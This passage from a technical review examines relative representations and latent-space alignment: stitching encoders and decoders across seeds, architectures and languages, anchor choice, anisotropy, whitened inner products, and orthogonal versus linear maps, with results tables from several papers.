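| Variational | Ordinary | Swapped | 98.5 | 119.0 | 69.0 | 78.6 | 91.3 |
| Variational | Relative | Own | 3.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Variational | Relative | Swapped | 13.4 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.0 |

Swapping parts between ordinary autoencoders fails. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the swapped autoencoders did no better on MNIST than filling every image with the same shade of grey, which gives an error of about 95. The swapped variational autoencoders produced recognisable images, but of the wrong things.

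The 2022 paper describes the improvement from relative representations as "up to two orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 100. For the same experiment, Maiorca gives a factor of 5 to 35 in his thesis, which matches the table. The largest gain is for autoencoders on MNIST (97.8 against 2.8) and the smallest is for variational autoencoders on Fashion-MNIST (119.0 against 24.0).

Even these factors depend on a baseline that fails completely, so comparing the swapped relative networks with the same networks left intact is more informative. If two encoders produced exactly the same angles, a decoder would get the same input from both, and swapping would not change the error. Swapping nearly tripled the average error of both kinds of network, so the angles must have differed between seeds. They also seem to have differed more for some pairs of seeds than for others, since the error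 of the swapped autoencoders on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 12.5 around its mean of 18.0.

The experiment shows that the angles agree well enough for a decoder to work with an encoder it was never trained with, but a low error after swapping wouldn't prove that the angles are equal. A decoder can turn slightly different lists of similarities into nearly the same image, which hides small distortions. Classifiers can hide larger ones, because an embedding may move a long way without crossing the boundary between two classes.

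It establishes this only for networks trained with the relative representation. Their decoders use only the angles between embeddings, so training might give them a different geometry from ordinary networks. For ordinary networks, the measurements of Li and Ni are more direct evidence.

Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, ran a similar test on networks that predict how a physical system will evolve. One of their systems was Lorenz-63, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. When they swapped parts among simple feed-forward networks, the error was 1.66 with ordinary embeddings and 0.38 with relative ones. Among transformers, the errors were 0.27 and 0.04. An intact ordinary feed-forward network also had an error of 0.38, so swapping with relative embeddings added little error. But an intact transformer had an error of 0.005,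 about a ninth of the error after swapping. A small mismatch in angles may matter more when the original predictions are very accurate.

### The cost of training on relative representations

A network with swappable parts is useful only if it also performs well before any swap. Moschella and colleagues found that relative representations reduced classifiers' performance only slightly. Over six seeds, F1 scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.15 points out of 100. On three citation graphs, where the classifier sorts scientific papers by subject, scores fell by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

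The exception was the drop of about two points on CIFAR-100. This is several times the standard deviation across seeds, which was 0.35 points with relative representations and 0.14 without, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reconstruction worsened more, with average error rising by 84% for variational autoencoders and slightly less for ordinary ones. The original paper concludes that relative representations work in training "without significant performance drops". Maiorca's thesis changes "significant" to "large", which describes the classifiers better but still understates the increase in autoencoder error.

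Because the anchors' embeddings move during training, Moschella and colleagues computed each update as if those embeddings were fixed, which they say makes training smoother.

### Similarity to a good model as a measure of performance

If good networks have similar angles, one could judge a new network, without labels for its data, by how closely its angles match those of a network known to be good. Moschella and colleagues tried this on Cora, one of the three citation graphs. They trained a reference model with good accuracy, and then about 2,000 others that differed in seed, number of layers, activation function, optimiser, length of training and other settings. All of them trained on ordinary embeddings, which the team later converted to relative representations with 300 fixed anchors. A model's score was the average cosine similarity between its relative representation of each paper and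 the reference model's.

Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate. The score also followed accuracy during training, with an average correlation of 0.955. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy and similarity to a trained model both normally rise as a network learns, and two rising curves correlate strongly even if one is a poor guide to where the other will end up. The 0.955 doesn't measure how well the score ranks finished models against each other, which is what matters when choosing among them.

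The average also leaves out models whose validation accuracy never reached 0.5. A model that learns nothing has nearly flat curves, and the correlation between flat curves is mostly noise, which is a reason to drop such models. But it means the figure of 0.955 doesn't show how the measure behaves on failed models, the ones a user would most want to detect. Applying the filter also takes labels, as does choosing a good reference model, and a user of a label-free measure would not have them.

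Cora is a single dataset with only seven classes. Good classifiers on it may resemble one another mainly because they all separate the same seven groups, and the resemblance may not hold for tasks that networks can solve in different ways. Maiorca's thesis again uses more cautious wording than the paper, describing the score as a "good proxy" for performance rather than the paper's "remarkably good proxy".

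Kucukahmetler and colleagues ran a harder test with forecasting networks. They compared each network's relative representations with those computed from the true system's observed states, rather than with another network's. As a check, they gave the network and the system different anchors, and the agreement disappeared. Across seven systems, more accurate networks generally had relative representations more similar to the system's, especially among feed-forward networks.

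Between architectures, though, similarity can be a very poor guide to error. On Lorenz-63, transformers and feed-forward networks had almost the same similarity to the true system (0.73 and 0.71), but the feed-forward networks' error was 78 times higher. One type of recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, had a similarity of 0.91 and an error 32 times that of the transformers. Similarity can also fail to track error during training. On most systems, recurrent networks had high similarity early on, and it stayed about the same while their errors fell. High similarity to a good reference is therefore some evidence that a network is good, but low similarity is not much evidence that it is bad.

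### Swapping the parts of trained agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and its own actions determine which situations it sees. Two agents trained from different seeds therefore don't have quite the same training data, which makes agreement between seeds less likely.

In *R3L* (2024), an extension of a 2023 workshop paper, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues studied agents that play video games from screen images. They divided each agent into an encoder, which turns the image into an embedding, and a controller, which chooses an action. Most of their tests used CarRacing, a game seen from above in which the agent drives around a randomly generated track. They varied the grass colour, the camera distance and the task.

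The team had no ready-made dataset from which to take anchors, so they made matching images of green and red grass by either replaying the same sequence of actions in both versions of the game or recolouring the images. They also replaced the anchors' embeddings with a moving average, because training became unstable when the embeddings changed too quickly.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) later took ordinary agents, trained without relative representations, and used the matched images to fit an affine map from one agent's latent space to the other's (*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*). The table gives average CarRacing scores for encoders and controllers trained on the same grass colour but from different seeds.

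| Grass | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, swapped | Relative, intact | Relative, swapped | Ordinary, swapped with a fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 829 | 175 | 832 | 781 | 822 |
| Red | 854 | 43 | 797 | 776 | 807 |
| Blue | 852 | 11 | 811 | 792 | 814 |

With relative representations, swapping lowered the score by at most 51 points. Combining an encoder trained on one colour with a controller trained on another worked about as well, with scores from 787 to 810. The team estimates that training a separate agent for each of the sixteen combinations of four visual styles and four tasks would take 52 hours, while training four agents and recombining their parts would take 13.

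The fitted map did slightly better than relative representations and needed no special training. But an affine map can stretch and shift the latent space, so its success is evidence that the two spaces are linearly related, not that their angles match.

Other conditions were harder. Encoders trained with a distant camera scored between 527 and 605 when paired with controllers trained on the normal view, compared with 820 when intact. On a version of the task that penalises high speed, swapped relative agents scored between 268 and 564. Swapping accounts for only part of those low scores, since intact relative agents scored 624 and intact ordinary agents scored 996. The fitted map, which starts from ordinary agents, raised the swapped scores to between 746 and 824 for the three colours of grass.

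Three Atari games gave much worse results. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, intact relative agents won nearly every point. After swapping, average scores ranged from −7 to 8, with standard deviations of 17 to 20. A spread that large around an average near zero is possible only if most games end in a clear win or a clear loss, so the angles probably matched well enough for some pairs of agents and not for others. In Boxing, intact agents scored between 88 and 95 and swapped ones between 11 and 66. In Breakout, training on relative representations lowered the score on the plain background from 298 to 146, and swapping lowered it further to 71.

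Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that Atari games need more precise actions than CarRacing, where a driver can correct a small mistake a moment later. If that is right, a good score after swapping depends on how much error the task tolerates as well as on how similar the latent spaces are. Results from LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, also suggest this. With the fitted map, matching images had average cosine similarities above 0.9, but under normal gravity swapped agents scored only 8 to 52, compared with about 200 for intact agents. The team couldn't train agents on relative representations for this game.

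In a similar test with robots, *Policy Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated robot arm from four seeds and found latent spaces that looked like approximately rotated copies of one another. It then combined parts of policies trained on different tasks and different arms, a larger change than a new seed. In the three easiest combinations, the new policies succeeded in 17% to 27% of attempts with relative representations and 7% to 14% without. In the five harder ones, success rates were at most 15% either way, and relative representations often made no difference or lowered the success rate. On a real arm, the combined policy pushed a cube to its goal in 8 of 20 trials with relative representations and never without them.

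Jian and colleagues concluded that relative representations do not make the latent features strictly invariant, so swapped policies still need some further training. *Perception Stitching* (2024), which applies the method to robots with cameras, also identifies the lack of strict invariance as a major cause of failure.

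## Stitching tests on encoders of different architectures and languages

Besides repeated training runs, Moschella and colleagues tested word embeddings, language models for four languages, and image encoders with different architectures. They used pretrained encoders that had not been trained on relative representations, so any agreement between them arose independently of the method.

### Two sets of word embeddings

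FastText and Word2Vec are sets of 300-dimensional English word embeddings trained on different texts. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 words that appear in both and converted their embeddings to relative representations using 300 randomly chosen anchors. The average cosine similarity between a word's two embeddings rose from 0.01 to 0.86.

Retrieval is a better test than average cosine, which can be high even when the match is poor, as happened with the two vision transformers. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction, so the right word nearly always came first. Choosing the anchors by farthest point sampling lowered the average cosine to between 0.81 and 0.83 without making retrieval worse.

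The two models' nearest neighbours match less closely. The average Jaccard similarity between the sets of ten nearest neighbours was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. A similarity of 0.34 corresponds to about five shared neighbours out of ten, whereas two random sets of ten from 20,000 words would almost never share any. Maiorca's thesis describes the figure as an average overlap, correcting the 2022 paper's statement that neighbourhoods are "matched exactly 34% of the time".

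### Reviews in four languages

Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive English product reviews from negative ones, using embeddings from an English RoBERTa model. They then replaced the encoder with a Spanish, French or Japanese RoBERTa and gave it reviews in that language. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Encoder and reviews | Ordinary embeddings | Relative, translated anchors | Relative, Wikipedia anchors |
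|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With ordinary embeddings, the classifier does about as well as guessing on the other three languages. With relative representations and translated anchors it does much better, although it still gets 34% of the Japanese reviews wrong.

Part of the drop from English to Japanese comes from the Japanese encoder being weaker, since it scores only 81.0 even with a classifier trained on Japanese reviews. Replacing each encoder's own classifier with the English one lowers the score by about 7 points for Spanish and French and 15 for Japanese. Transfer from Japanese is also the hardest, with a classifier trained on Japanese reviews scoring between 68.7 and 76.5 on the other languages.

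When a multilingual model is available, it does better than stitched single-language models. XLM-R learned many languages together, so its ordinary embeddings are already compatible across them. In a harder version of the task, predicting ratings of one to five stars, a classifier trained on English XLM-R embeddings scored 58.0 on Japanese reviews, compared with 37.3 for the stitched models. Using relative representations with XLM-R lowered its Japanese score to 48.5.

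Performance also drops when the encoders share a language but differ in architecture. Moschella and colleagues swapped classifiers among four English models (two versions of BERT, plus ELECTRA and RoBERTa). On TREC, a dataset of questions classified by type, the average F1 score fell from 88.1 to 75.9. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, it fell from 97.4 to 80.5, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so some combinations must have worked far better than others.

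### Image encoders

The largest losses were on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Moschella and colleagues used three vision transformers (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-R50, a hybrid with convolutional layers) and one purely convolutional network, RexNet. Each column of the table shows one encoder's F1 scores with classifiers trained on the relative representations of each of the four encoders.

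| Classifier trained on | RexNet | ViT-B | ViT-R50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | 72.6 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 43.8 |
| ViT-B | 30.8 | 78.9 | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| ViT-R50 | 53.5 | 62.2 | 81.9 | 61.3 |
| ViT-S | 37.6 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 76.4 |

With 1,000 classes, guessing would score about 0.1, so every combination transfers a good deal. But swapping encoders lowers the score by at least 15 points in every case, and by more than 40 when a classifier trained on RexNet's representations receives ViT-B's.

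Swapping classifiers between encoders hurts more when the classes are harder to tell apart. CIFAR-100 labels the same images with 20 broad classes and 100 fine ones, so the difficulty can change while the images stay the same. Replacing ViT-R50's own classifier with ViT-B's lowered the score from 90.8 to 81.4 on the broad labels and from 85.0 to 66.7 on the fine ones, about twice the loss. The angles between embeddings seem to agree across these encoders well enough to separate flowers from fish, but less well for different kinds of flower.

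### Why angles fail to match

Using too few anchors, or redundant ones, loses information, but a shortage of anchors can't fully explain the ImageNet results. The shortage affected only RexNet, and swapping classifiers among the three transformers also reduced performance a lot.

Anisotropy, the uneven spread of embeddings over directions, is a more likely cause for transformers. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, point out that how high a cosine similarity must be to count as unusual depends on the number of dimensions. In 16 dimensions, random vectors often have high similarities. In 768 dimensions, their similarities typically stay within a few hundredths of zero, so the average of 0.93 between RoBERTa's sentence embeddings is extreme.

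A few coordinates are often responsible. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a coordinate in the last layer of the language model XLNet that averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero. In two of the model's layers, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens. Suppose two tokens share the value 180 in one coordinate, and the rest of their embeddings are perpendicular vectors of length 20. Their cosine similarity is then 32,400/32,800, or 0.99, which almost completely hides the right angle. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed such coordinates from nineteen text encoders and found that these coordinates accounted for the difference in performance between cosine similarity and rank-based measures.

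Anisotropy can take two forms, which need different remedies. One is a shift, such as a coordinate that is always near 180, and subtracting the average embedding (centring) removes it. The other is a stretch, where one coordinate varies much more than the others, and it remains after centring. Both matter because each network has its own shifts and stretches. If two networks had the same ones, their angles would still match.

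Svendsen and colleagues also blame the loss of each vector's length, but this probably matters least here, because converting an encoder's embeddings to relative representations without swapping anything lowered ImageNet scores by at most about 2 points.

### Putting every coordinate on the same scale

The simplest remedy for stretches is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, do this before they compute cosine similarities. They standardise because, with common activation functions such as ReLU, the changes to a layer that neighbouring layers can undo (a form of gauge freedom) are reorderings of its units and separate rescalings of each unit. A combination of the two, plus a shift, takes an embedding $z$ to $DPz + h$, where $P$ reorders the coordinates,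 $D$ is a diagonal matrix and $h$ is constant. Standardising removes $D$ and $h$, leaving only a reordering (and perhaps some changes of sign), which preserves all angles.

However, the standardised version is no longer invariant to general rotations. Suppose a network's two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Standardising turns the embeddings (2, 1) and (2, −1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If the original space is first rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have the same standard deviation, so standardising preserves the angles between centred vectors and the two embeddings stay 53 degrees apart.

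García-Castellanos and colleagues argue that this is a good trade-off in high dimensions, because reordering a random vector's coordinates can approximate any rotation of the vector. They acknowledge that the reordering depends on the vector. This seems to me a serious gap in the argument, because an angle involves two vectors, and reordering each one differently does not preserve it.

Their experiments are more convincing. They trained classifiers to predict ratings of one to five stars on 1% of the Amazon reviews, and adjusted the encoders during training. When they combined a French encoder with an English classifier, the F1 score was 31.2 with the original relative representations and 50.1 with the standardised ones. The French encoder scored 51.0 with its own classifier, so swapping barely lowered the score. But the original version did badly even without a swap. It scored 23.5 on English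 reviews, compared with 58.3 for ordinary embeddings and 60.3 for standardised relative ones, so much of the improvement comes from making training work at all.

García-Castellanos and colleagues also tried topological densification, a regulariser that packs the embeddings of each class together. For each class, it connects the embeddings in a training batch by the shortest possible tree and penalises branches whose length differs from a chosen value. Applying the penalty only before or only after the conversion to relative representations worsened performance. Applying it both before and after raised the swapped scores by about one point, which is comparable to the variation between runs.

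### Learned anchors and a whitened inner product

In May 2026, Svendsen and colleagues proposed replacing both the random anchors and the cosine similarity. Their anchors are weighted averages of many inputs. For encoder $i$, let the rows of $X^i$ be its embeddings of $K$ paired inputs. The anchors are the rows of

$$A^i = P X^i,$$

where each row of $P$ contains weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. Every encoder uses the same $P$, so an anchor is the same mixture of inputs everywhere.

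Averaging reduces noise, so if each encoder displaces its embeddings by independent random errors, an equal average of 100 inputs has a tenth of the error of a single input. Svendsen and colleagues learn the weights by minimising a loss that spreads the anchors over the data, penalises anchors that point in similar directions and constrains their lengths. One version, called Multi, also trains on several encoders at once and makes their relative representations of the same input more similar. Neither version trains on the encoder used for the final test.

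In place of cosine similarity, they use the whitened inner product

$$s(x,a) = (x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. This is the ordinary inner product of the two vectors after whitening, so it keeps information about length as well as angle.

The result does not change under any invertible affine map. Suppose a second network embeds each input at $y = Vx + c$, so that its average embedding is $V\mu + c$. An anchor with weights $p_j$ becomes

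$$\sum_j p_j\,(Vx_j + c) = Va + c,$$

because the weights add up to 1. Subtracting the average therefore cancels $c$ and leaves $V(x-\mu)$ and $V(a-\mu)$. As derived earlier, whitening reduces $V$ to an orthogonal map, which preserves inner products, so $s(x,a)$ is the same in both networks.

For example, suppose two-dimensional embeddings have a mean of zero, variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes, and no correlation between the axes. The whitened inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is then 4/4 − 1 = 0. Doubling the first axis changes the vectors to (4, 1) and (4, −1) and raises the first variance to 16, so the whitened inner product is still 16/16 − 1 = 0, but the cosine similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.88.

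In their experiments, Svendsen and colleagues mix 15% of a uniform covariance into $\Sigma$ instead of using the exact formula, because inverting a small, badly estimated variance would magnify noise. This version is still invariant to rotations and shifts, but only approximately invariant to stretches.

### How well the remedy works

The table compares the remedy with random anchors and cosine similarity, using 300 anchors for each. The review classifiers label reviews as positive or negative, and the image classifiers use CIFAR-100's 20 broad labels. All figures are F1 scores, and the last column gives the Multi version.

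| Encoder | Classifier trained on | Encoder's own classifier, ordinary embeddings | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French reviews | German | 93.8 | 67.4 | 92.2 |
| English reviews | Chinese | 90.3 | 71.7 | 88.3 |
| RexNet | ViT-B | 81.6 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| ViT-B | RexNet | 93.2 | 77.7 | 91.6 |

Across all 20 pairs of languages and all 12 pairs of image encoders, the Multi version came within 3.4 points of the encoder's own classifier on ordinary embeddings. The distance between languages hardly mattered, and classifiers trained on German, English, Spanish or Chinese reviews all scored about 92 on French ones.

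Svendsen and colleagues' cosine results for RexNet conflict with those from 2022. On CIFAR-100, Moschella and colleagues reported scores of 53 to 60 when they applied classifiers trained on RexNet to transformers, and 75 to 80 the other way round. Svendsen and colleagues report 71 to 78 for the first direction and 53 to 57 for the second. The scores are so close to reversed that one of the papers may have swapped the labels for encoder and classifier. If the 2022 paper did, its suggestion that RexNet's classifiers suffered from having too few anchors would need to be reconsidered.

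Svendsen and colleagues also tested four small language models, GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B, on 3,300 English sentences generated from templates. They took one model's relative representation of a sentence and searched for the same sentence among another model's relative representations. With cosine similarity and random anchors, the right sentence ranked first between 0.3% and 9.9% of the time. With the remedy, it ranked first between 82% and 96% of the time and in the top five at least 97% of the time. Template sentences vary in limited ways, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary text.

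The learned anchors also need more paired data. Random anchors require only 300 matched inputs, whereas the learned anchors came close to their best performance on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 to 10,000. Using them across two languages could require thousands of translated sentences.

### What success after whitening implies

A good score with the whitened inner product supports a weaker claim than the one from 2022. It is evidence that the networks share an affine structure, but it does not show that their raw angles agree, because two networks related by an affine map get the same whitened representations whether or not their angles originally matched.

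The poor cosine scores suggest that the raw angles differ, but they don't show by how much. Svendsen and colleagues based their baseline on the 2022 method, which does not centre the embeddings, so some of the improvement may come from removing shifts. Centred cosine similarity would also remove them. A more direct way to test whether two networks differ by more than a rotation and a shift is to fit one map limited to those two operations and another that is more general, then compare the results.

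The affine relation is also only approximate. If it were exact, whitening would make any set of paired anchors work, but random anchors often gave lower accuracy with the whitened inner product than with cosine similarity, even though retrieval improved. Learned anchors with cosine similarity did no better than random ones. Accuracy rose substantially only when Svendsen and colleagues combined learned anchors with the whitened inner product, presumably because whitening magnifies the differences between individual embeddings and averaging then reduces them.

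### Can stitching prove that two networks are alike?

If two networks are similar enough, stitching should work. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* makes this precise by bounding the error of a stitched model in terms of kernel alignment, a score closely related to CKA.

However, the bound in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) holds in only one direction, so successful stitching does not imply that the networks are similar.

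Researchers had reasons to doubt that success with a trained stitch shows that two networks have similar representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected the stitch was finding some other representation that happened to produce the right outputs. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared stitches trained on the final task with direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the second network's own embeddings.

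Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching between networks that use different information. They gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. One network had been trained on images with random colours, so it had learned to recognise only the shape of the digit. The other had been trained only on patches of colour. They froze both networks and trained a linear stitch between them on the coloured digits. The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

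To rule out the possibility that the colour network had passed on information about shape without using it, the researchers fed it plain patches of colour, with no digits in them, and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. The combination sorted the patches into ten classes with 100% accuracy. They also replaced the first network with random noise, clustered around one random vector for each class. When they stitched this noise into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was at least 96%.

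Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching works largely because the embeddings form well-separated clusters, regardless of what information produced the clusters. Accuracy fell when they added more noise around each cluster. Clustering could also explain why densification slightly improved the results of García-Castellanos and colleagues.

These stitches are trained on labels, so they can match red to zero or any other class. Zero-shot stitching doesn't allow this, because the paired anchors fix the correspondence in advance, but it can still match networks that use different features. If each digit always has the same colour, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape sort the images into the same ten groups. After neural collapse, both place the ten class averages at equal angles, so their relative representations match. Clustered noise would probably pass the test too if the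 anchors were paired by class, since random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and, once centred, also lie at almost equal angles.

Accurate classification after a swap is therefore weak evidence when there are few classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Finding one word among 20,000 is much stronger evidence, because two networks that shared only the same few clusters could not do it.

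Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism and propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network gives it almost the same embedding as the image. They then train the stitch on these artificial inputs, with the second network's outputs as the target. If the second network relies on different features, it represents the artificial inputs very differently from the original images, and the stitch learns the wrong correspondence.

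Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 networks, one of which had learned to rely on a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Ordinary stitching made this network look very similar to a normal one in the deeper layers, even with direct matching. Under the stricter test, the agreement fell to chance, while much more of it remained for a normal network trained from another seed. The test does not work if the stitch learns from the true labels, since these do not depend on what the second network detects. The researchers note that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their measure against, and they tested it only on image classifiers.

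## Comparisons of rotation with other maps between latent spaces

Fitting several kinds of map between two latent spaces and testing each on held-out inputs can show how the spaces are related. If they differ only by a rotation, a map that can also stretch should do no better than a rotation. General linear maps belong in the comparison because, by linear identifiability, even two models with identical outputs may differ by a stretch.

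### Direct translation

Direct translation fits a map between the embeddings that two networks give to the same inputs, then passes the first network's translated embeddings to the second network's existing decoder. Unlike relative representations, it doesn't require training a new decoder, but it needs a separate map for each pair of networks.

Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' centred embeddings of the same $n$ inputs. Procrustes alignment looks for the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises

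$$\|XQ - Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. The singular value decomposition writes $X^\top Y$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i \ge 0$. The trace then equals $\sum_i \sigma_i z_i$, where the $z_i$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $V^\top Q^\top U$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, which gives

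$$Q = UV^\top.$$

Without the constraint, ordinary least squares gives the linear map

$$W = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

Both solutions start from $X^\top Y$. Procrustes alignment replaces its singular values with 1, so the resulting map cannot stretch the space. Least squares divides by the variance of the source embeddings, so in directions where they vary little, a small error in $X^\top Y$ can become a large error in $W$.

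Suppose one network embeds two inputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another embeds them at (2, 0) and (0, 1). The best orthogonal map from the first space to the second is the identity, which misses the first target by 1. The best linear map doubles the first coordinate and fits both pairs exactly. The linear map is better if the second network stretches that axis for all inputs, but if the 2 is peculiar to one input, the map will wrongly double the first coordinate of every new input.

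### Pretrained encoders

In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) compared these maps on six image encoders and seven language models. For each encoder and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the ordinary embeddings, then tested it on embeddings translated from the other encoders. They fitted each map on about as many pairs of embeddings as there were dimensions, and padded the shorter embeddings with zeros when the widths differed. They fitted the affine map by gradient descent instead of using a formula. The table gives average accuracy over the combinations.

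| Dataset | Encoder's own classifier | Relative representations | Orthogonal | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, broad labels | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, fine labels | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
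| AG News (news topics) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The orthogonal map beat least squares on all nine datasets. The affine map could have reproduced any orthogonal map, but its additional freedom raised accuracy by at most 0.03. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the relation between these encoders is mostly orthogonal. (The scores for relative representations look unusually low. Moschella and colleagues had reported 75.9 out of 100 on TREC for swaps among four of these encoders, so a linear classifier may be a poor choice of decoder for them.)

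However, the "orthogonal" translations in the table can stretch the latent space. Before fitting, the team standardised every coordinate in both spaces, and afterwards they restored the target's original scales. With $S_X$ and $S_Y$ for the diagonal matrices of standard deviations and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ for the averages, the full translation is

$$x \;\mapsto\; (x-\mu_X)\,S_X^{-1}\,Q\,S_Y + \mu_Y,$$

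which preserves angles only in special cases. A second set of results avoids this problem, because the team scaled each embedding to length 1 instead of standardising the coordinates. The orthogonal map's accuracy then fell by at most 0.03 on the image datasets and 0.06 on the text datasets. So most of its success does not depend on stretching the axes.

As further evidence, Maiorca and colleagues replaced the least-squares solution with the nearest orthogonal matrix. They report that this improved accuracy or lowered it only slightly, as one would expect if the solution was already nearly orthogonal. But accuracy on TREC fell sharply, from 0.74 to 0.57. With unit-length embeddings, the same step raised accuracy on MNIST from 0.61 to 0.90. A gain that large suggests that least squares had fitted stretches that were mostly noise.

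### Autoencoders

In the same paper, Maiorca and colleagues concluded that the latent spaces of autoencoders, by contrast, are related by a broader class of maps than the orthogonal ones. They trained two copies of a convolutional autoencoder from different seeds on each of four image datasets, and fitted maps between the 500-dimensional latent spaces with 1,000 pairs. The advantage of the broader class was small. The average cosine similarity between translated and target embeddings was 0.94 to 0.96 for affine maps and 0.90 to 0.94 for orthogonal ones, and reconstruction errors differed by at most 0.01.

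*On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces* (Lähner and Moeller, 2023) found a much larger advantage. They trained small convolutional autoencoders on MNIST and compared a linear map with a rigid one, which can only rotate, reflect and shift. The table gives reconstruction errors on test images after they fitted each map on the whole training set.

| Latent dimensions | Intact autoencoder | Rigid map | Linear map |
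|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.899 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.549 |
| 30 | 0.483 | 0.535 | 0.492 |
| 50 | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.485 |
| 150 | 0.472 | 0.487 | 0.474 |

With 50 dimensions, the rigid map added 0.060 to the error of the intact autoencoder and the linear map added 0.009. Much of the rigid map's added error came from one autoencoder, because every rigid map to or from it did badly.

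Relative representations were introduced with a picture in which the two-dimensional latent spaces of different runs look like rotated copies of each other. In the two-dimensional comparison here, neither map worked well, and a small neural network trained to translate between the spaces reached an error of 0.704. The runs apparently differed by more than a linear map. These autoencoders may have trained less consistently than those of 2022, but the result is a reason not to generalise from the picture.

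Lähner and Moeller also translated between a convolutional autoencoder and a fully connected one, both trained on Fashion-MNIST. With 100 dimensions and 200 pairs, the rigid map had an error of 0.355 in one direction and 0.713 in the other, while the linear map had errors of 0.162 and 0.141. Without translation, the autoencoders had errors of 0.045 and 0.058, so even the linear map roughly tripled the error. Relative representations of the existing encoders did worse than the linear map, but Lähner and Moeller could not explain why and suspected a bug in their code.

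### Why the results differ

Both studies found that autoencoders are not related by rotations alone, but they differ on the size of the effect. Only one tested pretrained encoders with classifiers.

| | Maiorca and colleagues, classifiers | Maiorca and colleagues, autoencoders | Lähner and Moeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Pretrained, different architectures | Same architecture, two seeds | Mostly same architecture, several runs |
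| Pairs | About one per dimension | Two per dimension | Usually two or more per dimension, up to the whole training set |
| Rescaling before rotation | Every coordinate, or every embedding | Every coordinate | None |
| Result | Orthogonal beats least squares | Affine slightly better | Linear clearly better |

Scale probably matters a lot in this comparison, because a rigid map cannot enlarge or shrink a latent space. If the target embeddings are an exact copy of the source embeddings at twice the size, the angles match perfectly, but the best rigid map still leaves a quarter of the target's variance unexplained. Lähner and Moeller describe relative representations as lists of Euclidean distances, which would make a rigid map the right comparison, but the original method uses cosine similarity. Their experiment therefore tests a stricter claim than the original 2022 one, and some of the linear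 map's advantage may come from rescaling alone.

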